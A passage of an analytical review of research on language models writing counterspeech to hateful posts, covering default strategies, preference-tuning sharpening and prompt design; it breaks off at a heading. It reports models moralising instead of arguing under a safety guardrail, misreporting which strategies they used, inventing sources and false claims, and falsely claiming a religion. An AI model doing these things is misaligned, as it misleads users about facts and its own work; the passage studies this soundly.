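The 74% and 90% in the table measure different things. In the free-choice condition, the prompt didn't specify a relation for the new comment, so the 74% is the share of replies that fitted the relation GPT-3 had just generated. The other 52 replies may have been good counterspeech that was mislabelled. The 90% is the share that fitted a relation specified in the prompt. Hassan and Alikhani compare the two figures directly and conclude that a model follows a relation better when the prompt specifies it for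 the new comment than when only the examples have relations.

The 90% compliance rate measures how often GPT-3 did what the prompt asked, and is the better evidence that a user can control the kind of reply it writes. But it probably overstates that control. The assigned relations came from human replies, so a large share of them were Comment and Correction. These are easy to satisfy because almost any reply that opposes a comment gives an opinion of it or disputes something in it. Hassan and Alikhani do not break the 90% down by relation, so GPT-3 could have complied nearly every time with Comment and Correction and much less often with a rare relation such as Parallel.

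The judging was also lenient. Judges decided whether a reply respected the relation indicated, which is easier than choosing one of ten relations without knowing the intended answer. The two annotators who did have to choose, when they labelled the Reddit pairs, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

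The paper does not report the chance agreement. If it was 25%, which is plausible when two labels dominate, the annotators picked the same relation for 0.25 + 0.62 × 0.75 ≈ 72% of the pairs. Compared with that, 90% would be remarkable, and a likely reason is that many replies fit more than one relation. A reply that is both a Comment and a Correction passes whichever of the two labels is in the prompt.

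### Where the variety came from

Comment and Correction were the most common relations in all three conditions. When the prompt included labels, GPT-3 wrote more replies of other kinds, such as Probing questions and Elaborations, and its replies were most varied in the assigned condition.

In the assigned condition, the labels given to GPT-3 were already varied. Hassan and Alikhani took the discourse relations from the human replies to the 200 test comments, so a model that followed them would reproduce the human mix. They acknowledge this, and note that other users can expect similar variety if they supply labels from a dataset like theirs. A user who faces a new hateful comment has no such label and would have to do a good part of the work, deciding how to answer, before asking the model.

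Human labels might also help by matching the kind of reply to the comment. Perhaps the parent's comment needed an explanation and a different one needed a question. Shuffling the labels among the 200 comments would have tested this. If GPT-3 had countered the comments equally well with shuffled labels, the labels would have helped only by adding variety.

The free-choice condition is more informative about the model, because GPT-3 picked the relations itself. It still used a wider range than in the baseline, which suggests that it could write other kinds of reply but seldom did so unprompted. It is unclear whether the paper's count for this condition uses the relations GPT-3 named or those judges found in the replies. The two differed about a quarter of the time, so the replies may have been less varied than their labels.

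The labels also allow an indirect comparison between GPT-3 and people. If the assigned condition roughly reproduced the human mix and was more varied than the baseline, the human replies must also have been more varied than the baseline. The same two strategies were most common in both GPT-3's replies and Reddit users' replies, but they made up a larger share of GPT-3's. GPT-3's default therefore appears to exaggerate a human tendency, at least among Reddit users who answer hateful comments constructively.

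Comment would probably be common in almost any conversation. Hassan and Alikhani took their relations from *Discourse Structure and Dialogue Acts in Multiparty Dialogue* (Asher, Hunter and colleagues, 2016), which used them to label group chats from an online version of the board game Settlers of Catan. *Molweni* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) applied the same relations to technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Comment was the most common of the 16 relations there too, at 31.7% of 78,245 links between messages, and its share was 45% among the ten relations that Hassan and Alikhani adapted. Since Comment is this common in chats that aren't about hate, a high rate of it is weak evidence of how a model opposes hate.

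Correction made up only 1.2% of the links in the Ubuntu chats but was one of the two most common relations in replies to hateful comments. This is desirable, since a correction at least engages with something the commenter said.

### How the survey joined two findings

Bonaldi and colleagues gave "denouncing, comment or correction" as examples of the general strategies models tend to use. The first example comes from Mun and colleagues, and the other two come from Hassan and Alikhani. Neither study measured all three.

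Hassan and Alikhani may have encouraged the combination. They call it unsurprising that Comment and Correction dominate the human replies, because users are more likely to correct or denounce hateful content than to ask questions. This treats Comment as roughly another word for denouncing, although they define it much more broadly.

The rate of Comments doesn't show how often a model denounces, because the two studies also counted differently. Take an invented reply to "women are shallow": "That's a nasty thing to say, and it's wrong, because plenty of women think deeply." Mun and colleagues would record both general denouncing and alternate qualities, while Hassan and Alikhani's annotators would have to choose between Comment and Correction. If they chose Correction, the denunciation would not be counted, so a model could denounce in every reply without any of them being labeled Comment.

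Conversely, a model could score 100% for Comment and close to zero for denouncing if all its replies were like one that a model wrote from the plain prompt in Lin and colleagues' experiment. That reply begins, "I understand you're upset and we might disagree", and asks to keep the conversation respectful. Its most natural label is Comment, or perhaps Acknowledgment, and it hardly denounces anything.

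"General" also doesn't describe Correction well, because most corrections have to be specific to the claim they correct, although a few, such as "That is false", could go under any post. If GPT-3 mostly wrote claim-specific Corrections, its default was more specific than denouncing, and the survey was wrong to list this fairly good tendency as a weakness.

On Reddit, both studies found a model that, when not given a named strategy, relied more than people did on moves that people also make. This claim is weaker than the survey's, and it depends on an indirect comparison for GPT-3 and on the unanswered question about examples in GPT-3's baseline.

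*Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of harmful content and language models, reports that Hassan and Alikhani's method gives "more diverse and contextually relevant responses". The claim about diversity is right, with the reservations above. The human judges checked whether replies countered the comment, were offensive or matched the relation, but did not rate their relevance.

### The survey's advice on prompts

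Bonaldi and colleagues drew two recommendations from the literature. They prefer few-shot prompts to prompts with one example or none, because counterspeech is a specific task. They also advise giving the model clear and specific instructions to get more fine-grained replies.

Hassan and Alikhani's experiment supports the advice about instructions, since GPT-3 usually produced the relation the prompt specified. It does not clearly support the advice about examples, because both labelled conditions had examples, the baseline may have had them too, and no condition varied their number.

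More recent evidence suggests that the kind of extra detail in a prompt matters, since stating the stereotype a message implied apparently did not help unless the prompt also described how the stereotype worked. In *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, three native speakers rated English replies by the model Ministral to 25 hateful messages. The replies averaged 3.37 for effectiveness when the prompt contained only the message. Adding the implied stereotype lowered the average to 3.09, while two prompts that also analysed the stereotype's characteristics raised it to 4.33 and 4.40. Ratings for specificity followed the same pattern. With 25 messages, the drop could be noise, but the rise is large.

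*In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) describes a writing tool that still uses few-shot prompting. For each post, the tool searches Multitarget-CONAN for similar examples and puts them in the prompt, instead of using the same examples every time. Its developers chose this partly to limit the computation needed, and they did not test whether the matched examples improved the replies. They observe that no method of generating counterspeech is best in every setting. The tool's examples come from the dataset in which Mun and colleagues found denouncing in nearly half of the replies, so a model that imitates them closely may learn to denounce.

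## Why models settle on these replies

Models may denounce because the people whose writing they learned from did so. Raters who judge a model's answers during training may also reward the ones that sound familiar, and safety training may discourage a model from engaging with hateful claims. Finally, a neutral prompt gives so little information that a reply suited to any post may be a sensible choice. All four explanations could be true at once. Researchers have tested parts of them on counterspeech, but most of the evidence about training comes from other tasks, such as writing poems and solving maths problems.

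### Imitating people

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. At this stage it is called a base model, and it tends to write each kind of reply about as often as that kind follows similar text in the collection. If most replies to hateful posts in the collection denounce the posts, most of the base model's replies should too.

Many people, especially crowd workers, respond to hate speech by denouncing it. *Machines Against Rage* (Bonaldi, 2025), a doctoral thesis on generating counterspeech, quotes a typical crowd-written reply: "Stop using racist and medical conditions as an insult." Anyone can write this in seconds without knowing anything about the group under attack, whereas giving a counterexample requires such knowledge. Mun and colleagues suggest that models may have seen too few examples that contradict stereotypes.

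One of Bonaldi's experiments fits this suggestion. Bonaldi trained GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, further on Multitarget-CONAN. When the training data covered the group under attack, raters gave the replies about 2.6 out of 5 for specificity. When Bonaldi removed all examples about that group, the score was between 2.1 and 2.2. The comparison is rough, because the test messages differed and the second set of models had less training data. But the lower score is what we would expect if a model trained on few replies defending a group falls back on ones that would defend anybody.

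Copying frequent denouncing from training data can't fully explain these replies, because models also wrote vague ones after training on better material. Bonaldi compared five older models, including GPT-2, after training each on Multitarget-CONAN, a dataset built to have richer arguments than crowd workers supply. Annotators noticed that some replies used "our brothers and sisters" for whichever group was under attack. Most of these replies came from BERT. None of the five models had gone through preference tuning or safety training, so a model can write vague counterspeech without either.

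Imitation also doesn't easily explain how often GPT-4 denounces. It denounced more often than people did on both ChangeMyView and Multitarget-CONAN, and a model faithfully imitating those people would have matched them. But GPT-4 learned from far more than those two sources. A prompt that asks how to respond to a harmful post resembles a request for advice, and published advice about hateful posts may well denounce more than forum users do. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training data, so outside researchers can't check this.

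### Rewarding familiar text

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by training it on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning, which uses judgements of which answers are better, normally comes next. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these judgements contain a typicality bias, meaning that people favour familiar, easy-to-process text even when it is no better.

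They looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal ratings for correctness. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, where "typical" means that a base model gives it a higher probability. Zhang and colleagues express the bias as

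reward = quality + α × log P_ref(reply | post)

P_ref is the model's distribution before preference tuning, and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

Preference tuning typically maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original distribution. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The best solution to this problem is already known: multiply P_ref by exp(reward / β) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The typicality part of the reward then contributes a factor of P_ref^(α/β), which combines with the original P_ref:

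P_tuned(reply | post) ∝ P_ref(reply | post)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality / β)

If raters have no typicality bias, α is 0 and the exponent is 1. Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1, which widens the gaps between common and rare replies, an effect called sharpening.

Suppose a model could give any of four equally good replies to a post, each using a different strategy. The quality term then cancels out, and only the exponent matters.

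| Reply | Before tuning | Exponent 2 | Exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denounces | 40% | 53% | 64% |
| Corrects a fact | 30% | 30% | 27% |
| Asks a question | 20% | 13% | 8% |
| Gives a counterexample | 10% | 3% | 1% |

The third column is each original share squared (0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01), then divided by the sum of the squares, 0.30. The counterexample almost disappears, although no rater thought it worse than the denunciation.

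The exponents here are invented. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per token (roughly, per word), but the formula uses the probability of the whole reply, so their estimates of α can't be used in it directly. Developers also choose different values of β.

Sharpening should reduce the use of specific strategies even more than the table suggests, because it acts on individual replies. Suppose half of a model's replies denounce, using five stock wordings with a probability of 10% each, and the other half give counterexamples, naming 50 different people with a probability of 1% each. At an exponent of 2, each stock wording becomes 100 times as likely as each counterexample, up from 10 times, and the share of replies that denounce rises from 50% to 91%. So generic replies could become more common just because their wordings recur.

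#### Do raters of counterspeech have this bias?

Bonaldi's comparison of older models comes closest to an answer. Each model wrote replies using four methods. One of them, beam search, looks for the most probable whole reply, which is roughly what extreme sharpening would produce. The other three picked each word partly at random. Two trained annotators rated 1,000 replies to 200 hateful messages.

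| | Beam search | Methods with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.15 to 3.32 |
| Specificity (1 to 5) | 2.50 | 2.65 to 2.72 |
| Annotator would use the reply | 83% | 72% to 76% |

The annotators preferred the more probable replies even though they found them less specific. A model tuned on preferences like these would learn to write generic counterspeech. But the beam search replies were also more grammatical, which mattered with models this weak, so the annotators may not have preferred them for being typical.

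By contrast, the crowd workers in Mun and colleagues' study chose denouncing least often. If the raters that AI companies employ share this preference, the quality term favours counterexamples and counteracts sharpening. In the table of four replies, an exponent of 2 raises the ratio of denunciations to counterexamples from 4:1 to 16:1. The ratio would stay at 4:1 only if exp(quality / β) were four times as large for the counterexample as for the denunciation. It is unknown whether companies' raters react to counterspeech more like Mun's workers or more like Bonaldi's annotators.

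GPT-4's replies fit the sharpening account only in part. The two most common strategies in Multitarget-CONAN's replies were alternate qualities and general denouncing. Models used both far more, with alternate qualities rising from 54.0% to 94.4% and denouncing rising similarly. But GPT-4 also used the rarer strategies more, whereas sharpening should have made them rarer. On ChangeMyView, denouncing was the least common of the six strategies in people's comments, while alternate qualities appeared in 84.8%. Sharpening that distribution would have reduced denouncing, yet GPT-4 did more of it. The account can hold only if GPT-4's distribution before tuning differed from that of ChangeMyView members, which is possible.

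#### Lost variety after tuning

Models' replies usually become less varied as developers train them to be assistants. Zhang and colleagues asked successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to continue poems, and scored how much the results differed in meaning. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning. Supervised fine-tuning thus removed more than half of the variety, and preference tuning removed about half of what remained. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found the same steady decline in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, with a further loss in a final stage of reinforcement learning.

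Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, show that the stage at which a model's answers lose variety depends on the training data. They tested versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, with 16 answers to each prompt. A version that learned from the reasoning of just two other models lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and 4% in preference tuning. A version trained on a broader mix of examples lost 38% and 23%. Both kept a little over a third of the original variety. The second version started from a checkpoint of the first, so the two aren't fully independent, but the comparison is still evidence that preference tuning isn't the only cause. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

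In this study, the reasoning version lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and contested topics, compared with 62% across all tasks. The models' wording stayed varied, or became more so, while the meaning narrowed. A reader who skims a batch of counterspeech could easily miss this repetition, because the replies would be worded differently.

This loss of variety is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models produce more varied text than the human writing they should match, and that supervised fine-tuning can bring a model closer to its target whether its output starts out too uniform or too varied. A developer with a representative sample of good counterspeech might therefore be able to train a model to reproduce the sample's mix of strategies.

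None of this later work used counterspeech. It also measured variety rather than strategy, and a model could lose variety by giving a counterexample every time. Sharpening can explain how a weak default becomes a strong one, but not why the default is denouncing. That depends on what was common before tuning or on what raters like.

### Avoiding harm

Safety training teaches a model not to produce harmful content, and a hateful post is full of words and claims that call for caution. Denouncing the post carries little risk, but arguing with it often means repeating the stereotype and making further claims about groups. Even a reply like "Plenty of men are shallow too" makes an unflattering claim about men. A cautious model might therefore condemn the post without answering its argument.

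*Is Safer Better?* (Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment on this idea. The researchers took 227 messages from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, choosing or lightly editing them so that each contained an argument with at least one premise and a conclusion. They asked Mistral Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, to write counterspeech of no more than two sentences. For half of the 1,626 replies, they added a guardrail as a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's request. It told the model to avoid "harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content" and to promote fairness and positivity. The researchers chose this model because it appeared to have had no safety training, so they could turn the guardrail on and off while keeping everything else the same.

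Seventeen graduate-level volunteers rated 285 sampled replies, 50 of them duplicates, on scales from 1 to 5. Cogency measured the number and soundness of the reasons in a reply. A reply scored 1 if it gave no relevant reason, 3 if it gave one sound reason, and 5 if it gave several. Suitableness covered politeness and whether the reply defended the group under attack. Some prompts asked for a response to the message in general, and others singled out a part of it. The second row of the table covers only the general prompt, which is the closest to neutral.

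| | With guardrail | Without guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency, all replies | 3.04 | 3.38 |
| Cogency, general prompt only | 2.78 | 3.53 |
| Relevance | 3.62 | 3.86 |
| Informativeness | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Suitableness | 4.59 | 4.59 |

Both differences in cogency are statistically significant. The replies without the guardrail gave better reasons and were no ruder.

Two Mistral replies to the same forum post look very much like a denunciation and a correction. The post claimed that aid would never bring Black people into the civilised world. With the guardrail, the reply was four sentences long, twice the limit. It described the statement as harmful and unethical, warned that it led to prejudice and violence, and ended with a call for a more equitable society. Without the guardrail, the reply was two sentences long and stated that no scientific evidence supported the claim and that civilisation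 comes from culture and cooperation.

The researchers didn't count strategies, so it is unclear how typical this pair was. They did count stock phrases such as "let's embrace" and "it is crucial to", and 58.6% of these occurred in replies with the guardrail. Since the two sets were the same size, the guardrail made such phrases about 1.4 times as frequent, but the other 41.4% came from a model with no guardrail and, apparently, no safety training.

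A more serious limitation is that the guardrail was a prompt. An instruction to be positive and avoid negative content is close to an instruction about style, so some effect on style is to be expected. Safety training changes the model itself and may work differently. The researchers also examined a later version of the same model, which gave unsafe answers to 17.7% of 113 dangerous or offensive requests, compared with 56.6% for the version they used. They suspected that Mistral had added safety training to the later version, so they did not use it. Comparing the two versions' counterspeech would have helped test the effect of safety training, although the versions may have differed in other ways too. The ratings were also noisy. Agreement between volunteers ranged from 0.2 to 0.46 on weighted kappa, and the general prompt accounted for only 68 of the 285 ratings.

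Mun and colleagues' study allows another indirect comparison, between GPT-4, which OpenAI put through both preference tuning and safety training, and Alpaca, which had only supervised fine-tuning on examples written by an OpenAI model. Denouncing made up nearly the same share of the strategies each model used on ChangeMyView, and Alpaca gave even fewer counterexamples than GPT-4. If preference tuning or safety training were the main reason for the lack of counterexamples, Alpaca should have given more. Alpaca's small size and limited knowledge more likely explain why it gave so few. But Alpaca may also have learned the OpenAI model's habits from its training examples, so the comparison doesn't rule out either preference tuning or safety training as a cause.

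### What the prompt leaves out

A neutral prompt leaves out whom the reply is for, what it should achieve and what stereotype the post implies. Suppose a model can't tell whether the user wants to persuade the post's author, comfort the people under attack or set an example for bystanders, and each is equally likely. A reply written for one of these purposes might score 9 out of 10 for that purpose and 3 for each of the other two, which averages 5. A general reply that scores 6 for every purpose scores higher on average, although it is never the best reply for any of them. Training that rewards good ratings across many users would favour the general reply.

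On this account, the model has no fixed preference for denouncing and would reply differently if it had more information. Ordinary counterspeakers usually have more. ChangeMyView members, for example, know that a post's author wants counterarguments, but GPT-4 did not have that information. This may explain some of the difference between GPT-4's replies and the commenters'. According to *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), most research systems also write mainly from the hateful message and take little account of the conversation or the person they are answering.

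Crowd workers also lack this information, since they answer strangers' posts for no particular reader. Their replies and a model's could be similarly generic because the model imitates such replies, or because both are written without this information.

The guardrails study tested the effect of supplying one piece of missing information, which part of a message to answer. Replies scored 3.98 for relevance when the prompt singled out the hateful premises or conclusion and 3.50 when it singled out nothing, a significant difference. Pointing to the implied stereotype seemed to improve cogency only with the guardrail on, from 2.78 under the general prompt to 3.27. With the guardrail off, cogency was 3.53 under the general prompt and 3.48 with the stereotype. These groups are small, but the pattern suggests that Mistral could find something to argue against without help unless the system prompt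 steered it away.

Bonaldi and colleagues found that replies aimed at the implied stereotype repeated one another's phrases more than any others did, with a repetition score of 8.46 against 6.99 for the general prompt, so the extra information didn't make replies more varied. Many hateful messages share a few stereotypes, so a model that answers the stereotype has fewer distinct claims to answer. Nobody appears to have tested whether naming an audience or a goal, but not a strategy, changes how often a model denounces. This would be the most direct test of the explanation and would require few resources.

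### Developers' guidance on moralising

The two best-known public documents on how models should behave both discourage preaching. In the first version of its Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI commented that refusals should usually be a sentence long and never preachy. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution says its model Claude should avoid lecturing or moralising when nobody has asked for ethical guidance. Anthropic's 2023 constitution contained principles for a model that compared pairs of answers during training. One principle was to prefer the less harmful answer but avoid any that were too preachy. In the sharpening formula, a principle like this lowers the quality score of preachy replies, which makes them less likely after tuning.

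This guidance is mainly about how a model treats its own user, so it may not reduce denouncing in counterspeech. Someone who asks for counterspeech wants help opposing a third person, and has arguably asked for moral criticism. A model could denounce whoever wrote each hateful post without ever lecturing a user. The guidance would affect counterspeech only if a model that learned to avoid a preachy tone with users also avoided it in text it writes on their behalf. This is plausible, since models often generalise a style beyond their training cases, but it is a guess.

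Mun and colleagues' count predates the Model Spec, and no one has repeated the count on newer models, so it is unknown whether the guidance has made models denounce less.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Several of the explanations predict generic replies, so more examples of such replies won't help to choose between them, but experiments that change one factor at a time would.

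| Explanation | Experiment | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating people | Give a base model hateful posts, laid out as forum threads for it to continue | It already denounces more than it does anything else |
| Rewarding familiar text | Compare the same model just before and just after preference tuning | Common replies gain and rare ones lose, whatever their strategy |
| Avoiding harm | Train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they get safety training | The copy with safety training denounces more, even if denouncing was rare beforehand |
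| Missing information | Add an audience and a goal to the prompt, but no strategy | The same model denounces less when the goal is to persuade the author |

The second experiment is already feasible, because the developers of Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 have released versions from each stage of training. It could also show whether preference tuning favours denouncing as such or only favours what was common. For any two replies A and B to the same post, the sharpening formula gives

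log [P_tuned(A) / P_tuned(B)] = (1 + α/β) × log [P_ref(A) / P_ref(B)] + (quality of A − quality of B) / β

A researcher could write many pairs of replies, each with a denunciation as A and a counterexample as B, and measure each reply's probability under the model before and after tuning. Plotting the log ratios after tuning against those before should give roughly a straight line, and a slope greater than 1 would be evidence of sharpening. If two replies were equally probable before tuning, the first term on the right is zero, so sharpening can't favour either. Any advantage the denunciation has after tuning would then have to come from the quality term, meaning that the raters, or the safety rules they followed, rewarded denouncing itself.

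Users of closed models can't calculate these probabilities, but they can try the prompt that Zhang and colleagues recommend, which asks for five responses with an estimated probability for each. On the poem task, this kept about two-thirds of the base model's variety even after preference tuning, compared with 24% for an ordinary request. If the same prompt produced sound counterexamples to a stereotype, the model must already have been able to write them. If it produced five versions of the same denunciation, it would be more likely that the model lacked the knowledge. A control condition should ask for five replies without probabilities, because in Zhang and colleagues' study this made jokes almost as varied as the full prompt did. Human raters scored variety at 1.83 out of 4 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain list of five and 3.01 for a list with probabilities.

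## How naming a strategy changes the reply

When an instruction names a strategy, the user chooses it instead of the model, and the model only has to carry it out. Its ability to do so varies a great deal from one strategy to another. GPT-3 usually complied with the discourse relation in its prompt, but many of those relations were easy to satisfy. Other researchers have asked for harder things, such as jokes and stories.

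Instructions also differ in how tightly they constrain the reply. The strictest give the model the first words of its reply. Others name and define one strategy, offer several to pick from, or only tell the model who to pretend to be. With looser instructions, the model can more easily return to its default strategy. A user can also leave the strategy open and give the model more information about the stereotype it should oppose.

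### Fixing the first words

A reply that starts with "Why do you think" will almost always be a question. In *On Zero-Shot Counterspeech Generation by LLMs*, Saha, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used openings like this to steer four older models: GPT-2, DialoGPT (which Microsoft built from GPT-2 using Reddit conversations), Google's Flan-T5 and ChatGPT. For the first three, they added the opening after the hateful post and let the model continue. They instructed ChatGPT to start its reply with the opening.

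They collected openings for six types of counterspeech in three ways:

- *Manual*: two of the researchers read human replies of each type and wrote two or three openings, such as "Please do not say" for denouncing.
- *Frequency-based*: they took the first four words of every human reply of a type and kept the five most common openings, such as "I am a christian" for affiliation.
- *Cluster-centred*: they grouped the human replies of a type by meaning, found the three replies nearest the middle of each of the ten largest groups, and used their first four words. This gave 30 openings per type, such as "how do you know" for questions.

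A classifier then assigned each reply to one of the six types. The table shows how often ChatGPT's replies received the intended label. Each range covers four datasets of hateful posts.

| Type | No opening | Manual | Frequency-based | Cluster-centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | 2–7% | 2–7% | 51–54% | 26–35% |
| Denouncing | 9–64% | 39–71% | 30–66% | 43–69% |
| Presenting facts | 28–88% | 62–93% | 65–96% | 52–87% |
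| Pointing out hypocrisy | 1–10% | 2–10% | 6–13% | 7–12% |
| Humour | 0% | 0–2% | 0% | 0–1% |
| Questions | 0% | 0% | 0–1% | 0–1% |

The method worked best for affiliation. ChatGPT almost never wrote an affiliation reply when given no opening, but did so about half the time with the frequency-based openings. Manual openings, such as "I also belong", made no difference. The frequency-based openings probably worked because "I am a christian" already fully states an affiliation, so the reply counts as affiliation before the model adds anything.

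For the three smaller models, manual openings worked best for denouncing, facts and humour. For instance, the share of DialoGPT's replies to Reddit posts classified as humorous rose from 47% to 75%. Some of this gain probably came from the opening alone, because the classifier presumably scored it along with the rest of the reply, and one of the manual openings for humour was "This is funny". One DialoGPT reply that starts this way continues with a confused remark about Donald Trump.

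The result for questions is harder to believe. No model reached 10%, although the openings were the beginnings of questions and the classifier was nearly perfect at recognising questions people had written. The models had to write at least 40 tokens, or about 30 words, so many replies may have followed the question with several statements. The classifier could give each reply only one label and may have based it on those statements.

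Each reply received one label, so the column without openings is also a rough count of ChatGPT's default strategies, which varied with the posts. On posts from Gab, a lightly moderated social network, 88% of the replies presented facts and 9% denounced. On CONAN, a dataset of hateful messages about Muslims, 28% presented facts and 64% denounced. All the CONAN figures in that column add up to 106%, so at least one is wrong, but an error of that size would not remove the contrast. The "facts" label only means that a reply sounds factual. A reply can also both denounce and correct, as when ChatGPT called it "unfair and untrue" to blame all Jews for the attacks of 11 September 2001.

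Asking ChatGPT for a type it already favoured could make that type less common. Denouncing on CONAN fell from 64% to between 30% and 43%, and facts on Gab fell from 88% to between 52% and 65%. The openings may have suited these types less well than what ChatGPT would have written by itself. For example, one of the frequency-based openings for denouncing was "Why is this a", which is an awkward way to start a denunciation.

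An opening can also make a reply untrue. Responding to a post that claimed women should not vote, ChatGPT began a "facts" reply with "I am a Muslim" and explained what Islam teaches about equality. The post had not mentioned Islam, and ChatGPT has no religion. The phrase presumably came from human replies to posts about Muslims, where it made sense.

### Naming and defining a type

When a prompt names and defines a strategy, the model still chooses the wording. In *CrowdCounter*, the ordinary prompt defines counterspeech and asks for a reply, while the type-specific prompt also defines six types and names the one to use. The researchers first trained DialoGPT, Flan-T5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 on the dataset, in which 44 crowd workers had written replies of assigned types, so the results reflect this training as well as the prompt.

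Two other models, GPT-4 and a version of Flan-T5 trained for labelling, then checked whether the replies matched the requested type. Each range covers the four models that wrote the replies.

| Requested type | Score from Flan-T5 | Score from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of consequences | 76–94% | 92–99% |
| Questions | 68–92% | 89–96% |
| Empathy or affiliation | 11–32% | 37–84% |
| Humour | 25–31% | 6–17% |
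| Contradiction | 2–5% | 70–87% |
| Shaming | 0% | 27–43% |

The Flan-T5 score also drops when a reply contains extra types, but not by enough to explain the large gap for contradiction. Both labellers also did poorly on human replies. Every model scored zero for shaming, and it seems more likely that the labelling failed than that no model could write a shaming reply.

The results are more informative where the labellers agree. The models could give warnings. They could also ask questions, which suggests that the near-zero figures from Saha and colleagues were an artefact. Like ChatGPT in the earlier experiment, they were seldom funny. One of Flan-T5's attempts at humour contained no joke and told the poster "you might be biased" and then "you are a good person".

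Warnings were also the least varied type of reply for all four models. Many amounted to "You can be banned for this", which would fit under any post that breaks a site's rules. A model can therefore follow the instruction almost perfectly and still write a generic reply.

The paper concludes that naming a type makes replies more relevant but worse written. It measures relevance with an automatic score for how close a reply is in meaning to a human reply to the same post, and this score improved in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and type. But the human reply was always of the requested type, so naming the type gave the model a hint about the reply it would be compared with. The score for language quality fell in only 14 combinations and rose in 8, and Llama 3 had the largest falls.

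The type of reply requested also affected the toxicity scores a classifier gave. Llama 3's average score fell by about two-thirds when the prompt asked for warnings, and rose from 0.16 to 0.30 when it asked for questions. Some of this rise may be classifier error. *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (Ngueajio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2025) found that a similar classifier often flagged counterspeech as hateful because the counterspeech repeated the claim it opposed. A reply that asks what someone has against a group has to name the group, and may repeat the insult.

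### Offering a menu

Some prompts describe several strategies and let the model choose. *Debunking with Dialogue?* (Lisker, Gottschalk and Mihaljević, 2025) offered four: correcting claims with facts, giving an alternative explanation, telling a story that counters the claim, and encouraging critical thinking. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, each answered 152 posts from X that promoted conspiracy theories, for a total of 456 replies. Only 17 of the posts contained hate speech, so this evidence comes from a related task.

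The prompt explained each strategy in detail and asked for as many as possible, "but at least two". It also asked the models to report which ones they had used. These are the percentages of replies in which they reported each strategy:

| Strategy | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 63% | 94% | 83% |
| Alternative explanation | 89% | 76% | 49% |
| Storytelling | 5% | 2% | 5% |
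| Critical thinking | 93% | 73% | 89% |

The reports were unreliable. They fully matched the researchers' labels in only 40% to 42% of cases, and more than a quarter of Llama 3's and Mistral's replies had no report. But the researchers agreed that the models avoided storytelling, finding only 3 effective uses of it in 456 replies.

A menu allows this because a model can satisfy it without changing much. Four strategies, each used or not used, make 16 combinations. The instruction to use at least two rules out 5 of them, and 4 of the remaining 11 contain no story. If the instruction does nothing except rule out combinations, the new share of any permitted combination s is

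P(s | post, menu) = P(s | post) / P(at least two strategies | post)

If, without the menu, half of a model's replies used at least two of the strategies and 1% combined a story with another strategy, the menu would raise the share of stories to 0.01 / 0.5 = 2%. The real effect may be larger, because reading about storytelling should make a model somewhat more likely to try it, but the reported rates are about this low.

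The instruction to use "as many as possible" should have pushed the models towards all four strategies, but their self-reports averaged between 2.3 and 2.5, much closer to the minimum. The prompt also limited replies to 200 tokens, or about 150 words, which leaves little room for a character, an obstacle and a resolution alongside two other strategies.

To see whether GPT-4o could tell stories at all, Lisker and colleagues removed the other three strategies and tried again on 76 posts about topics such as chemtrails and vaccines. About 60% of the replies contained a story. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers chose posts that were better suited to storytelling, and the 60% includes stories that weren't effective. But the increase is far too large for these differences to explain, so GPT-4o could tell stories but rarely did when it had other strategies to choose from.

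The stories were mediocre, with an average rating of 2.82, about the same as factual replies under the menu. They often fitted the topic but missed the conspiracy theory's central claim. The prompt asked for credible, well-known figures, but in one story GPT-4o invented "Jessica the pilot".

The menu didn't prevent generic replies within a strategy either. The prompt suggested encouraging critical thinking by asking why a theory should be true or why its source was credible. GPT-4o labeled 93% of its replies as using this strategy, but they rarely contained a question. The models often just wrote that critical thinking was essential, which could be a reply to any of the posts. Llama 3 was the most repetitive, beginning 181 sentences with some version of "It's important", "It's crucial" or "It's essential".

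The models also sympathised with fears that the posts did not express. The prompt asked them to acknowledge fear only when a post was mainly based on it, which the researchers thought was true of fewer than 5% of the posts. GPT-4o treated fear as a main motive in 52% of its replies, typically by starting with a phrase like "It's natural to feel concerned". Removing fear from the prompt's examples of emotions did not stop this.

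More seriously, about 10% of replies contained invented or false claims. The prompt had encouraged the models to cite experts and reputable studies, and they sometimes made up a source or attributed a real figure to the wrong report. Users who ask for facts should therefore expect to check them, which takes away some of the time saved. The experiment dates from late 2024 and the models had no reference material, so the rate could be quite different for a current model with search.

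### Giving the model a role

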